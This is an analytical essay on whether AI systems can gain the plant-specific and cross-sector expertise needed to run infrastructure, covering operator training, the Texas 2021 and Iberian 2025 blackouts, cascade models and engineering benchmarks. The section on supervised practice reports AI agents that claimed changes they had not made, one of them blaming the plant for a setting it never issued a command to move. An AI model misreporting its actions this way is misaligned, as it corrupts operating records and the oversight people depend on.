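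Training continues after the exam. Southern Nuclear (2021), a company that runs reactors, says operators spend one week in the classroom and simulator for every five weeks of work. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Worker Training*, they also learn about recent modifications to their plant. A power reactor operator who doesn't work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in a quarter must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before resuming their duties.

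Some of these requirements exist because people learn slowly and forget, and an AI system might not need them. Others exist because plants differ and keep changing, which would matter just as much for an AI system. An AI system that could pass the tests could in principle pass them at every plant in the country, which no human operator has time to do. But it would have to pass them separately at each plant, and its knowledge of each plant would need updating after every modification.

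### Wrong records at San Bruno

On 9 September 2010, a gas pipeline owned by Pacific Gas and Electric ruptured in San Bruno, California. The explosion and fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated, found that the pipe had failed at a lengthwise seam, which a welder had joined only partway through the wall before the company installed the pipe in 1956. The company's records listed the pipe as seamless, so anyone who relied on them to plan inspections had no reason to look for a bad seam.

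An AI system working from the same records would have started with the same false information, but it might have caught the error. The investigators also noted that no qualified American manufacturer was making seamless pipe of that diameter when the company built the line. A system that combined the company's records with knowledge of the history of pipe manufacture could have flagged the entry as almost certainly wrong, though someone would still have had to test the pipe to find out what was in the ground.

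### Records, sensor readings and search

A trial in South Korea shows how much an AI system can learn about a plant from its records. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) ran the trial on a plant that dries air for a test chamber at their own energy research institute. The plant is a research facility rather than a utility, but it runs on commercial equipment and several research groups use it daily.

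Four AI models attempted nine tasks with different amounts of information. The tasks came from the plant's history. Five involved reading the plant's display correctly, and four involved diagnosing real incidents. Each task contained a trap, meaning the wrong conclusion that the data most strongly suggested. For instance, the label on one humidity reading implied the wrong location.

When the models saw only raw numbers and controller addresses, they avoided the trap in about 6 percent of trials. Names and units raised this to about 60 percent, and a written description of the plant, about 45,000 characters long, raised it to 80 percent. The description included how the machines affect one another, which sensors have known faults, and what operators had learned from some past incidents. This last gain is uncertain because there were only nine tasks, and its 95 percent confidence interval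 runs from 3 to 38 percentage points.

Sensor readings are therefore of limited use to a system that lacks information about the sensors' faults. At this plant, one dew-point sensor reads too high, and the relative humidity sensors become unreliable in very dry conditions, which are the conditions the plant mostly runs in. A newcomer who trusted these sensors would misread the plant, even with a strong knowledge of physics.

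The description helped where it contained the answer. In three tasks whose answers it stated, the models avoided the trap 45 to 70 percentage points more often. In two diagnosis tasks whose lessons it left out, the rate rose by 13 points in one and fell by 3 in the other. General ability did not make up for missing facts about the site. On a broader measure, the share of correct findings reported, the smallest model scored 0.74 with the description, and the largest, with about 80 times as many parameters, scored 0.67 without it. This matters for confidential knowledge because a company can run a small model on its own computers and keep its records on site.

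How the knowledge reached the models also made a large difference to this score.

| What the models received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Names and units only | 0.57 |
| The same, plus a search tool for the plant's documents | 0.60 |
| The same, plus tools for looking up facts in a structured database | 0.64 |
| The same, plus the written description, placed directly in the instructions | 0.78 |

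The searchable documents contained more information than the written description, but the models used the search tool in only 21 of 108 trials. In a separate experiment, Joo and Kim removed the lesson of an incident from the models' instructions and left it only in the operators' journal. In that incident, operators had stopped an oscillation in the drying unit by switching the unit from automatic to manual. Models earned full marks for this remedy when the lesson was in their instructions, but 41 percent when they had to find it in the journal.

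The failure to search looks like a weakness of particular models rather than a permanent limit. The largest model used the database tools in every trial and did about as well with them as with the written description. Developers can also make a system search before every answer. Still, the results are evidence against the assumption that a company only has to give an AI system access to its files. Someone at this plant had to turn the incidents into short lessons, and where nobody had done so, the models could learn from an incident only by searching for the original entry.

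### Interviews and observation

Undocumented knowledge can disappear when the people who hold it retire. Water Online's *Agentic AI Takes The Next Step In Addressing The Water Sector's Challenges*, an article supplied by a software vendor, cites an industry association's estimate that more than 30 percent of American water professionals will retire by 2030. *Expert Mind* (2026) describes an experimental system that records departing experts in the energy sector, indexes what they say and lets their successors ask it questions.

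An AI system can also conduct the interviews. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025), an AI agent asked a company's employees for parts of a description and used their answers to decide whom to ask next. It achieved a recall of 94.9 percent, often without speaking to the person who first had the information. However, the companies and employees were simulated. Real employees forget things and have other work to do, and some may not want to train a system that could replace them. Despite the title, the agent was also collecting knowledge that employees could state but that was scattered among them, so the experiment provides little evidence about tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense.

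An experiment in mathematics teaching comes closer to testing tacit knowledge. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, compared two sets of advice on how to respond when a child makes a mistake. Earlier researchers had drawn up one set by interviewing expert tutors. An AI model wrote the other after reading 320 conversations that included the experts' actual replies. The team gave novices one set or no advice and scored their replies from 0 to 10. Novices without advice scored 0.84 points below the experts, those with the interview-based advice scored 0.43 below, and those with the model's advice scored about the same as the experts. Advice the model wrote without seeing the conversations worked no better than the interview-based advice, so the benefit seems to have come from observing what the experts did.

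This is a counterexample to the claim that AI cannot acquire tacit knowledge, but it doesn't transfer easily to a power station. The clearest advantage of the model's advice was that novices wrote more caring replies, but a caring tone is not relevant to operating turbines. Their replies were not measurably more useful than those of novices who had the experts' advice, and an AI model did the scoring. More importantly, the text contained everything the tutors did, whereas a plant's computers record which control an operator moved and when, but not the noise that made her check the equipment.

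### Simulators and supervised practice

Human operators acquire much of their tacit skill through practice, and a simulator would let an AI system practise far more than any trainee. Nuclear plants already have suitable simulators, which operators use to rehearse leaks, power failures and other emergencies. Regulations require plants to keep testing their simulators and to correct any discrepancies they find.

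Simulators are a good remedy for lack of practice, but they reproduce only what their builders knew about the plant, so they cannot correct wrong records. A simulator of the San Bruno pipeline based on the company's records would have modelled the pipe as seamless, and no amount of practice on it would have revealed the weld.

Supervised practice on the real plant can expose such errors, because the AI sees how the equipment actually responds. Joo and Kim let AI agents adjust their plant in 14 runs, while a separate mechanism, the guard, checked each proposed action and blocked unsafe ones. The agents knew the target but not which setting they could change or by how much, and had to learn this from the guard's refusals. They brought the temperature or humidity into the target range in 12 runs. In the other two, the chamber was unusually warm at the start, and it is unclear whether the agents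 could have succeeded.

The agents' own accounts of their work were much less reliable. In at least four runs, they reported changes they had not made. One agent issued no commands for over three hours while reporting five changes, and when it noticed that the setting hadn't moved, it blamed the plant. For a second, stronger model, 4 to 19 percent of factual claims per run were unsupported, compared with 24 to 68 percent for the first. Still, the next learner, human or AI, uses the operating journal to find out what happened, so if agents write false entries in it, practice on site will create wrong records as well as correct them. Operators would do better to take the history from the guard's log of commands, which does not depend on the agent's account.

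### Rare faults and pooled experience

None of these routes works well for a fault that has hardly ever happened, since there are few records of it and nobody to interview. Sceptics can add that some skill depends on hearing, touch and moving around the site. An experienced operator may notice a warm bearing or a faint burning smell while passing on another errand. Microphones and vibration sensors can pick up part of this, and robots may eventually pick up more, but choosing good places for the sensors takes the kind of local knowledge that the system lacks.

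Optimists reasonably argue that one system can learn about rare faults from hundreds of sites. Suppose a certain pump fault occurs on average once a century at each plant. An operator who spends 30 years at one plant has about a one in four chance of seeing it. Across 300 similar plants, it occurs about three times a year, or 90 times during that operator's career. Even if experience from elsewhere is worth only a third as much, as in the nuclear industry's least generous ratio, the pooled record is far richer than one person's experience could be. People already share reports of unusual events, but nobody can read every sensor trace from 300 plants.

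Pooling also carries risks, because companies would have to share records that they now keep confidential. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a system trained on everyone's data makes it easier to combine information that its owners meant to keep apart. A malicious contributor could also corrupt what the system learns about every site. A company that withheld its records would avoid some of these risks, but the system would then have less information about its plant.

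Pooling also works only for faults that sites have in common. The Korean plant's records show that the drying unit can report normal operation while running through an abnormal cycle. Owners of the same commercial unit elsewhere might well benefit from knowing this, and a system with data from hundreds of the units could understand the problem better than any of their operators. The misleading humidity label, however, is specific to one plant, so data from a thousand other plants would not reveal it and might make the system more confident in the wrong reading.

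## Expertise about how infrastructure sectors depend on one another

A gas-fired power station cannot run without gas, and many of the wells and processing plants that supply the gas cannot run without electricity. This is an interdependency, meaning that each infrastructure needs the other to work. The British trains that stopped in August 2019 were a simpler case, because their dependence on the grid was one-way.

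An optimist would expect a general AI system to help most with the links between sectors, since these usually fall outside any one specialist's job. That expectation is reasonable if past disasters happened because nobody had combined knowledge from the different sectors. Official inquiries into two large blackouts, one in Texas and one in Spain and Portugal, give some evidence about whether that was the cause.

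### Four types of interdependency

The usual classification comes from *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001). An interdependency is physical if each infrastructure uses something the other produces, as with gas and electricity. It is cyber if an infrastructure relies on information that another carries. For example, a grid's control centre sends instructions over telephone and data lines, whose exchanges run on power from the grid. It is geographic if one local event can damage all the infrastructures involved, such as a flood in a tunnel that holds both a water main and a power cable.

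The remaining type, logical interdependency, covers links that work some other way, such as through contracts, prices or regulations. In Texas, for example, a gas well was assured of electricity during an emergency only if its owner had asked the local electricity company to treat it as critical. According to the Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) at George Mason University, most analyses concentrate on physical and cyber links, although logical ones matter too. Logical links are also easier to miss, because an engineer can't trace them by inspecting a site as they would a pipe.

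### How a failure can pass back and forth

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) presents a simple mathematical model of two networks that depend on each other. Its example is a power network, whose stations need computers to control them, and a communications network, whose computers need electricity. Each station is paired with one computer, and the two depend on each other. A station or computer works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main surviving part of its own network.

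Suppose six towns, A to F, each have one power station and one computer. Power lines join A–D, B–C, B–D, D–E and E–F. Communication links join A–B, A–E, C–D, C–E and E–F. A storm then destroys the power station in town A.

| Step | What fails | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Station A, then computer A | The storm destroys the station, and the computer loses its electricity. |
| 2 | Computer B, then station B | The computer's only link ran through A, and the station loses its control. |
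| 3 | Station C, then computer C | The station's only line ran through B, and the computer loses its electricity. |
| 4 | Computer D, then station D | The computer's only remaining link ran through C, and the station loses its control. |

Only towns E and F still have power and communications. A power engineer who looked only at the power lines would have expected to lose one station, because the other five remain connected without A. A communications engineer who looked only at the links would have expected to lose computers A and B. Neither would have predicted the failures in C and D. To find them all, the engineers would have had to exchange results repeatedly until nothing changed. A single system that knew both networks could work through the same steps by itself.

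For large networks with random links, the model gives exact results. Let k be the average number of links per node (a station or a computer), p the fraction of nodes that survive the initial damage, and P the fraction still working at the end. For a single network,

P = p × (1 − e^(−kP))

Here e^(−kP) is the chance that a node has no link to the surviving part of its network. A node in a pair of interdependent networks needs such a link in both, so if the networks have the same k, the bracket is squared:

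P = p × (1 − e^(−kP))²

With an average of four links per node, the difference is small at first and then very large.

| Nodes that fail initially | Still working, single network | Still working, interdependent pair |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | almost none |

The single network would not break up completely until 75 percent of its nodes had failed. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of this research, likewise describes how isolated networks fall apart gradually, while interdependent ones can collapse abruptly. An operator of two interdependent networks might therefore see little sign of trouble until just before the collapse.

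Buldyrev and colleagues also found that two interdependent networks are more vulnerable to random failures when each has a few very well-connected hubs than when all nodes have similar numbers of links, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network. In a single network, such hubs are a common way to improve robustness to random failures.

Real infrastructure differs from the model. Engineers don't lay power lines at random, and many sites have batteries or backup generators, so they don't depend completely on any one supplier. A follow-up with almost the same title, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), also covers networks that depend on each other only partially. The original model leaves out time, repairs and the overloading of lines. It also treats any group of nodes cut off from the main network as failed, although operators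 can run small sections of a grid separately. According to Power Peak Digest, Spain had eight such islands running within about three hours of the 2025 blackout. The percentages in the table therefore don't show how much damage a real grid can take. The model is useful mainly as proof that studying two networks separately, even correctly, can badly underestimate the combined danger.

### Texas, February 2021

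Texas came close to this kind of collapse during a severe freeze in February 2021. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) is the official inquiry by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, the grid reliability body. Most of the state is on its own grid, run by ERCOT, which could import only about 1,220 MW from its neighbours. Just over half of the grid's generating capacity burned natural gas.

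ERCOT's meteorologist began warning colleagues about the coming cold on 28 January, and on 8 February ERCOT told power companies to prepare. Gas production had started to fall by then. Gas wells also bring up water, which can freeze and block the equipment, and icy roads later kept crews from reaching some sites to remove the water. Over the following week, gas-fired power stations began to run short of fuel, while ice on the blades stopped many wind turbines.

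On the evening of 14 February, demand reached a winter record of 69,871 MW as people heated their homes. Power stations failed faster after midnight, and at 1:20am ERCOT ordered the local electricity companies to start disconnecting customers, but the frequency kept falling. If it had stayed at or below 59.4 Hz for nine minutes, relays could have disconnected another 17,000 MW of generation, perhaps blacking out the entire grid. It stayed that low for more than four minutes before the customer disconnections brought it back up.

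By 7pm on 15 February, the local companies had cut off 20,000 MW of demand. They disconnected some gas wells and processing plants, which further reduced the fuel supply to power stations. FERC and NERC found that ERCOT had not anticipated this, because ERCOT decided how much demand to cut while the local companies decided which circuits to switch off. The companies had lists of critical customers to keep connected, such as hospitals, but most of the gas facilities in the inquiry's survey were not on them.

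The failures also spread to the water supply. Broken pipes and power cuts lowered the water pressure, and more than 14 million people had to boil their water. Denton lost its gas supply and had to cut power to water pumping stations and nursing homes. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost electricity during the freeze, and at least 210 people died, most from causes connected to the power cuts.

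An expert in both gas and electricity could have warned ERCOT that cutting power to customers might also cut the fuel supply to power plants on its grid. Two transmission companies on the neighbouring grid to the north coordinated better with very little technology. During the freeze, they contacted gas operators and either kept the power on at their sites or checked that the sites had their own generators.

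The warning would probably have shortened the blackout in Texas rather than prevented it. Power loss caused 23.5 percent of the fall in gas production across the affected region, and gas shortages caused 27.3 percent of the power station failures. If the failures rose in proportion to the lost gas, about 6 percent of them (0.235 × 0.273) resulted from gas sites losing power. The share caused by operators disconnecting customers must be smaller than this rough estimate, because the weather also brought down power lines. Of the gas-fired units with fuel problems, 60 percent had failed or lost output by 14 February, before operators disconnected any customers.

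A cross-sector expert could have been more useful months earlier. Cold weather raises demand for electric heating, freezes wells and sends more of the remaining gas to homes, all at once. Yet official winter assessments assumed that gas-fired power stations could deliver their full output even without a guaranteed gas supply. The neighbouring grid expected almost 30,000 MW from its gas-fired units that winter and, at the worst point, lost over half of it to fuel problems. Only 29 percent of the units that ran short had guaranteed contracts for both gas and pipeline delivery. Someone who understood weather, gas contracts and power planning together would have had good reason to question the assessments.

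### The warning from 2011

Regulators had described the loop between gas and electricity ten years before ERCOT failed to anticipate it. A similar freeze in Texas and its neighbours in February 2011 left 4.4 million electricity customers without service at some point, according to NERC's *February 2011 Southwest Cold Weather Event*. The joint inquiry that followed attributed the loss of gas production mainly to frozen wells, icy roads and the deliberate disconnection of electricity customers.

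FERC and NERC list the recommendations from 2011 that could have helped prevent the later disaster. One was that electricity companies review which gas facilities were critical. Others were that power station owners give grid operators forecasts of their output in severe weather, accounting for gas shortages, and that they insulate their equipment, heat exposed pipes and train their staff for winter.

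These recommendations were voluntary. In Texas and the other regions where freezing was the main cause of failure, more than 40 percent of power station owners and operators told the 2021 inquiry that they had not adopted specific recommendations from 2011 or from NERC's later winter guidance. Owners pay every year to insulate their stations, but the public bears most of the cost of a blackout. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that the 2021 blackout cost the Texas economy $80 billion to $130 billion. FERC and NERC then recommended binding standards and a way for owners to recover the cost of meeting them.

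An AI system that had read the 2011 inquiry could have reminded ERCOT's operators of it at 1:20am, but by then they needed to know which circuits fed which gas sites, and nobody had compiled a full list. Site owners had to apply for protection themselves. FERC and NERC think the application form could have deterred gas producers from applying, because it stated that it did not apply to "field services".

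Even the specialists knew their own equipment poorly. Many owners didn't know the lowest temperature their power stations could withstand. Of the failures caused by freezing, 81 percent happened at temperatures above the unit's stated design minimum, partly because some designs took no account of wind or freezing rain. An AI system that combined these stated minimums across the state would have overestimated how much cold many power stations could withstand.

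The Texas case therefore gives only limited support to the view that the main problem was a lack of integrated expertise. The control room lacked that expertise, and it could have improved the winter plans. The greater obstacles were that owners had little incentive to prepare and that nobody with the authority to make them prepare did so.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The Iberian blackout better supports the optimist's case, although its causes lay within the electricity sector. They involved interactions between solar and wind farms, conventional power stations, transmission equipment and household solar panels, and different companies were responsible for each.

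This blackout began with a rise in voltage, which is roughly the electrical pressure on a line, whereas the British one began with a fall in frequency. Voltage depends on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, as can devices called shunt reactors.

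ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) traces the trouble back to about 10:30 that morning, when the voltage began to vary noticeably. The grid then began to oscillate. The French and Spanish operators followed an agreed procedure that damped the oscillations but also reduced the load on the lines, so the voltage rose, though it was still within the permitted range.

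Several other things left little room for voltage to rise further. The operators had disconnected some shunt reactors when the voltage was low during the oscillations. Staff had to switch them back on by hand, which took time, and at 12:32 only about 58 percent of their capacity was in use. Many solar and wind farms absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so they did not respond to changes in voltage. Some conventional power stations gave less support than the rules required and faced no penalty. Spain also allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, so its legal limit was close to the level at which generators disconnect to protect themselves.

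At 12:32:57 a transformer tripped and cut off 355 MW of generation near Granada. These generators had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose again. At 12:33:16 another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz, followed a second later by 928 MW in several provinces. Each loss raised the voltage further and caused more generators to disconnect. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first loss, the lines that kept Spain's grid synchronised with those of France and Morocco had disconnected. Relays had begun to cut off customers automatically, but this did not help against excessive voltage. If anything, it made the problem worse, because voltage rises when lines are more lightly loaded.

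Someone who understood all the parts could have seen during the morning that the measures damping the oscillations were also reducing the safety margin for voltage. The specialists had less reason to notice, because a solar farm that kept to its fixed ratio was operating in its normal mode and the engineers who damped the oscillations had followed the procedure. Operators also had no similar disaster to learn from, since ENTSO-E calls the blackout the first of its kind. Kasper Instruments failed in a similar way, because its engineers knew the components but had not kept up with how they fitted together.

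The pattern looks clearer in hindsight than it was. ENTSO-E's 49 experts took ten months to explain it, using data that no single operator had at the time. Many generators' protection settings differed from the official requirements, so a system that assumed compliance would have predicted the wrong disconnection voltages. Some of the evidence about very small solar installations came from one manufacturer of the equipment that connects them to the grid.

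Recognizing the danger could have helped in the two hours before the collapse, when operators still had time to switch in more reactors. In the last 24 seconds, only automatic equipment could have acted. A lasting remedy required new rules to make generators respond to voltage, improve protection settings and impose consequences on power stations that don't provide required support. ENTSO-E considers these remedies technically feasible already, and the trade publication Digital Substation describes the blackout as a failure of voltage management rather than of technology. Better integration might well have revealed the need for these changes sooner, but an adviser could not have made them.

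### How people combine cross-sector knowledge today

Emergency exercises can reveal weak links before a disaster. ERCOT runs winter storm drills, and the companies on its grid practise disconnecting customers, although they cancelled that training in the winter before the freeze because of the pandemic. Their plans were also designed for much smaller cuts than the 20,000 MW that ERCOT ordered. Such an exercise would reveal the link to gas only if someone from the gas industry took part and reported which sites had lost power. Since 2021, Texas law has required at least one such drill every summer and every winter.

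National laboratories study these links with computer models. According to a paper on the American Statistical Association's website, earlier software handled single infrastructures well but treated the connections between them ad hoc, so Los Alamos National Laboratory built simulations that cover several at once. The Energy Department's North American Energy Resilience Model is meant to combine models of electricity, gas, water and telecommunications and to test what happens when something fails. FERC and NERC used the model in their Texas inquiry.

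Such models need data from companies that may not collect it in compatible forms. The Texas inquiry had more than 50 experts, with separate teams for power stations, gas and grid operations, and they sent over 400 requests for data. They still could not determine how much gas production the deliberate power cuts had stopped, partly because gas companies keep records by a "gas day" that runs from 9am to 9am, while electricity companies use the calendar day. The gas companies' figures were also not detailed enough to separate events before the cuts from those afterwards. An AI system could have converted the records much faster, but it could not have supplied details that nobody recorded.

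Energy Department officials say AI is helping them find weaknesses in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another (Federal News Network, *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations*, 2026). The department's Genesis Mission is also funding AI tools that support grid operators in real time and speed up studies of new grid connections (Larson, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, 2026).

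These are sensible uses, because there are far too many possible combinations of failures for people to check by hand. An AI system could also compare a gas company's list of sites with an electricity company's map of circuits and find the wells that nobody had marked as critical. No expert in 2021 had finished this tedious work, though it would have been valuable. Both companies would need to share their records and have some way to check the results, especially if they relied on the same model and so shared its mistakes. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

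Texas has since tried to improve both regulators' knowledge of these dependencies and their authority to act on it. A June 2021 law set up a committee of the state's electricity and gas regulators and ERCOT to map the electricity supply chain, including the gas facilities that power stations depend on, and update the map every year. Gas facilities that appear on the map and directly supply power stations must prepare for extreme weather and submit to inspections. Some owners may prefer to stay off the map to avoid that expense. An AI system might notice a missing facility within minutes, but the regulator would still have to add it to the map and send an inspector.

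## Whether one model can be expert in many engineering fields

An AI system would need to know about gas production, electrical circuits and winter weather to find the Texas gas wells that nobody had marked as critical and to see why they mattered. It would need to know each field well to help run the gas and power networks. A model could have broad but shallow knowledge, or know several fields deeply but be unable to combine them in one problem. The optimist's case depends most on the ability to combine fields, which researchers have tested much less than breadth and depth.

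### The statistical argument for learning everything together

Language models tend to improve as developers train them on more data of every kind. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest that this may be an instance of Stein's paradox, in which pooling data on unrelated quantities can reduce the total error in estimating them. A small example shows why pooling helps and what its drawback is.

Suppose one company measures the temperature of a transformer, another the pressure in a gas main, a third the level of a reservoir and a fourth the width of a railway track. Each records how far its reading is from normal, on a scale where the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1. The transformer is actually 2 units too hot, and the other three quantities are exactly normal. The readings are 2, 1, −1 and 0.

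If each company trusts its own reading, the squared errors are 0, 1, 1 and 0, which add up to 2. The best-known joint method, the James–Stein estimator, pulls all the readings towards normal by the same proportion. For four quantities the formula is

joint estimate = (1 − 2/S) × reading

where S is the sum of the squared readings, here 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6. Every reading therefore shrinks by a third, and the estimates become 1.33, 0.67, −0.67 and 0. The total squared error falls from 2 to 1.33. But the transformer's own reading was exactly right, and the joint estimate is too low.

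Real readings are rarely exact, so averages over many sets of readings give a fairer comparison. If the measurement errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the expected squared errors are as follows.

| Quantity | True distance from normal | Expected squared error, separate | Expected squared error, joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer temperature | 2 | 1 | 1.39 |
| Each of the other three | 0 | 1 | 0.58 |
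| Total for all four | | 4 | about 3.1 |

Measurement error tends to spread readings out, so pulling them back towards normal improves the estimates overall. But it worsens the estimate of the one quantity that really is abnormal, which is the one an operator most needs to know about. If each sector has to be safe by itself, minimising the total error is the wrong goal, because a better estimate of a reservoir's level doesn't make up for a worse estimate of an overheating transformer's temperature. Statisticians have versions of the method that limit how far any one estimate can move, but these give up some of the overall gain.

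Language models don't use this formula, and varied training data may help them for other reasons. Fluid mechanics, for instance, applies to both gas and water. The example is mainly a reason to check a model's score in each field as well as its average.

### Breadth across fields

Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*, asked each of seven models more than 5,000 questions across nine fields, including civil, electrical, chemical and environmental engineering. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-5 scored between 4.36 in civil engineering and 4.59 in environmental engineering. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, scored between 2.77 in aerospace and 3.21 in industrial engineering. GPT-5's scores were higher and also varied less between fields, which is the opposite of what one would expect if breadth came at the expense of particular fields.

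Scores depended more on the type of question than on the field. The strongest models scored about half a point lower on design questions than on definitions. *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025), which introduces a set of design problems from several disciplines, also treats practical design as far harder than textbook problems.

AI models wrote the reference answers and did the grading, which makes these scores less trustworthy. Naser and colleagues reasoned that even strong models would score badly on a question with a wrong reference answer, and found that this might have happened on only 1.7 percent of questions. But models that learned from much the same textbooks could share a mistake, which this check would miss. No engineers took the test, so it is hard to know how a practising engineer would have scored.

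*Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Hu, Shan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 4,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese, covering nine areas of water engineering. At least three human experts reviewed each question. Ten large commercial models answered between 74 and 80 percent correctly. They averaged 83 percent on the power systems of hydroelectric plants and 79 percent on both meteorology and hydraulics, but only 71 percent on engineering safety and management and 70 percent on industry standards.

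The models were weaker on rules than on physics, and making them larger did not help much with rules. The large models beat six smaller ones by 28 percentage points on reasoning and calculation, but by only 9 on industry standards. Hu and colleagues point out that standards change often, so a model's training data can be out of date. An engineer who calculates a pressure correctly but compares it with last year's limit can still approve something unsafe. An operator can reduce this problem by giving the model the current standards, provided the model consults them.

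Four of the five best models came from China, and Hu and colleagues suspect that the language of the questions helped those models. Language may matter less than that suggests, because *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) found that it had only a small effect on how models performed on 433 questions in Persian and English, in subjects including power systems and control.

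Knowledge of oil and gas seems patchier. In *PetroBench* (2026), models averaged 49 percent on multiple-choice questions about underground reservoirs, although the best defined the field's terms almost as well as a textbook. According to the study, practical drilling knowledge, such as how to control well pressure, also appears much less often than theory in general internet text. A model may therefore sound equally fluent in two fields but be much more accurate in one.

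### Depth in one sector

Two 2026 tests of AI on power engineering had nearly opposite results. *PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026) tested ten models on 200 questions, and they answered 39 percent correctly. They were right 22 percent of the time when checking whether network limits were respected. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) covered 41 kinds of task, including calculating fault currents, setting relays and restoring supply after a fault. A program checked each answer by recalculating the physics. The two strongest AI agents met every requirement in 40 of the 41 published cases and in all 41 newly generated ones.

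Part of the difference probably comes from tools. Trashchenkov's agents could write and run code, and Chowdhury and colleagues found that their own models improved significantly with a numerical solver and verified network data. The questions also differed. Some in *PS-HalluBench* rest on a false premise, and others should be declined. Trashchenkov's tasks supply all the necessary data and involve networks with only a few connection points. They are a good test of whether an agent knows a method, but the problems in a control room are less neatly defined.

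In one of Trashchenkov's cases, three agents all correctly named the faulty section of line, but the marking program rejected their answer because of an error in its code. The program's own checks had missed the error because the reference solution relied on the same code. However, all three agents also failed a battery-scheduling task in the same way, so agreement between them did not always mean they were right.

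Nuclear power has a human standard against which to compare a model. Until 2021, trainee reactor operators in the United States took a 50-question exam on engineering fundamentals and needed 80 percent to pass. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) gave 14 past exams to Gemma 4 31B, a general model that runs on a single workstation. They chose a model of this size because nuclear companies often can't send plant data to an outside provider. They also tried giving it passages from engineering handbooks and training it further on 3,577 practice questions.

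| Version of the model | Correct answers | Papers passed, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| General model alone | 52% | 0 |
| With handbook passages | 62–65% | 0 |
| With further training | 76% | 4 |
| With both | 78–80% | 5–8 |

The ranges reflect two ways of dividing the handbooks into passages. Even the best version's result was borderline, and it was helped by practice questions from the same bank that the examiners used. Hwang and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but not practice questions that the examiners had reworded. Human candidates could study the same bank, so this isn't cheating, but the result partly measures exam preparation. The exam also left out emergency procedures and everything specific to one plant.

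*EngiBench* (2025) compared models with human experts on open-ended problems. The experts averaged 8.73 points and the models 5.37. The gap was smaller for the best models, which often scored above 7 at extracting information and weighing conflicting objectives. Other models were noticeably weaker on specialist knowledge and on handling uncertainty. These results are more than a year old, and newer models would probably do better.

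The evidence on rail is more limited. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026), ten users at one company wrote 67 questions about signalling specifications to help choose a model from those available in spring 2024. The small number of questions and the age of the models make this weak evidence of what current models know. In telecommunications, *TeleEval-OS* (2025) focuses on one activity, the scheduling of operations.

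Someone who claims that a model is expert in "infrastructure" is therefore generalising from some sectors to others. Sectors are also hard to compare because each has its own tests. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed AI agents in power systems, communication networks, vehicles and high-performance computing, and found the same gaps in evaluation in each field under different names, including a lack of standard tests for trustworthiness.

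### General models against specialists

Becker and Murphy's model of the division of labour left open whether narrow training would improve an AI system that already had broad training. In the nuclear exam, narrow training raised the score by 24 percentage points without the handbooks. This favours specialised models, at least among models small enough to run on a workstation. Hwang and colleagues did not compare their specialised model with the largest general models, which might have passed without any extra training. An operator that can't send its data to those models may still prefer the specialised one.

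Further training may also have made the model worse at questions with diagrams. Without the handbooks, its accuracy on these questions fell from 71 to 65 percent, while its accuracy on text-only questions rose from 47 to 78 percent. Only 136 questions had diagrams, so the fall could be due to chance. If it was real, it resembles the transformer example, where the total improved and one part got worse. A company that trains a general model on its own sector should check whether the model has become worse at the other tasks the company uses it for.

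Specialisation sometimes adds less. *A Driver Advisory System Based on Large Language Model for High-speed Train* (2025) compared a model trained on railway material with general Chinese models. The railway model scored between 3 and 8 percent higher on railway expertise but did only modestly on laws and regulations, perhaps because the general models had already learned them. The scores measured how much each answer's wording overlapped with a reference answer, so an answer that left out a "not" could still have scored well.

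In *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a much more specialized language model to move a reactor's control rods so that the reactor reaches a chosen power. The model has 360 million parameters, about 1/86 as many as the model tested on the nuclear exam. It came within 1 percent of the target power in 6 percent of runs after training on 1,000 simulated examples, and in 92 percent after training on 100,000.

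Lee and colleagues contrast this with general models that can interpret images, which get only 50 to 53 percent on basic physics tasks such as judging speed from a video. Judging speed from a video is a different task from controlling a reactor, so the results aren't directly comparable. The specialist also had an easier task than operating a plant, because it made one adjustment at a time in a simulator, under normal conditions and with no faulty sensors.

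An operator could use a general model together with a specialist like this one. The general model could work out what power the reactor should reach, then call the specialist to determine how to move the rods. The solver results in *PS-HalluBench* suggest that this coordinating arrangement can make up for some of a general model's weaknesses.

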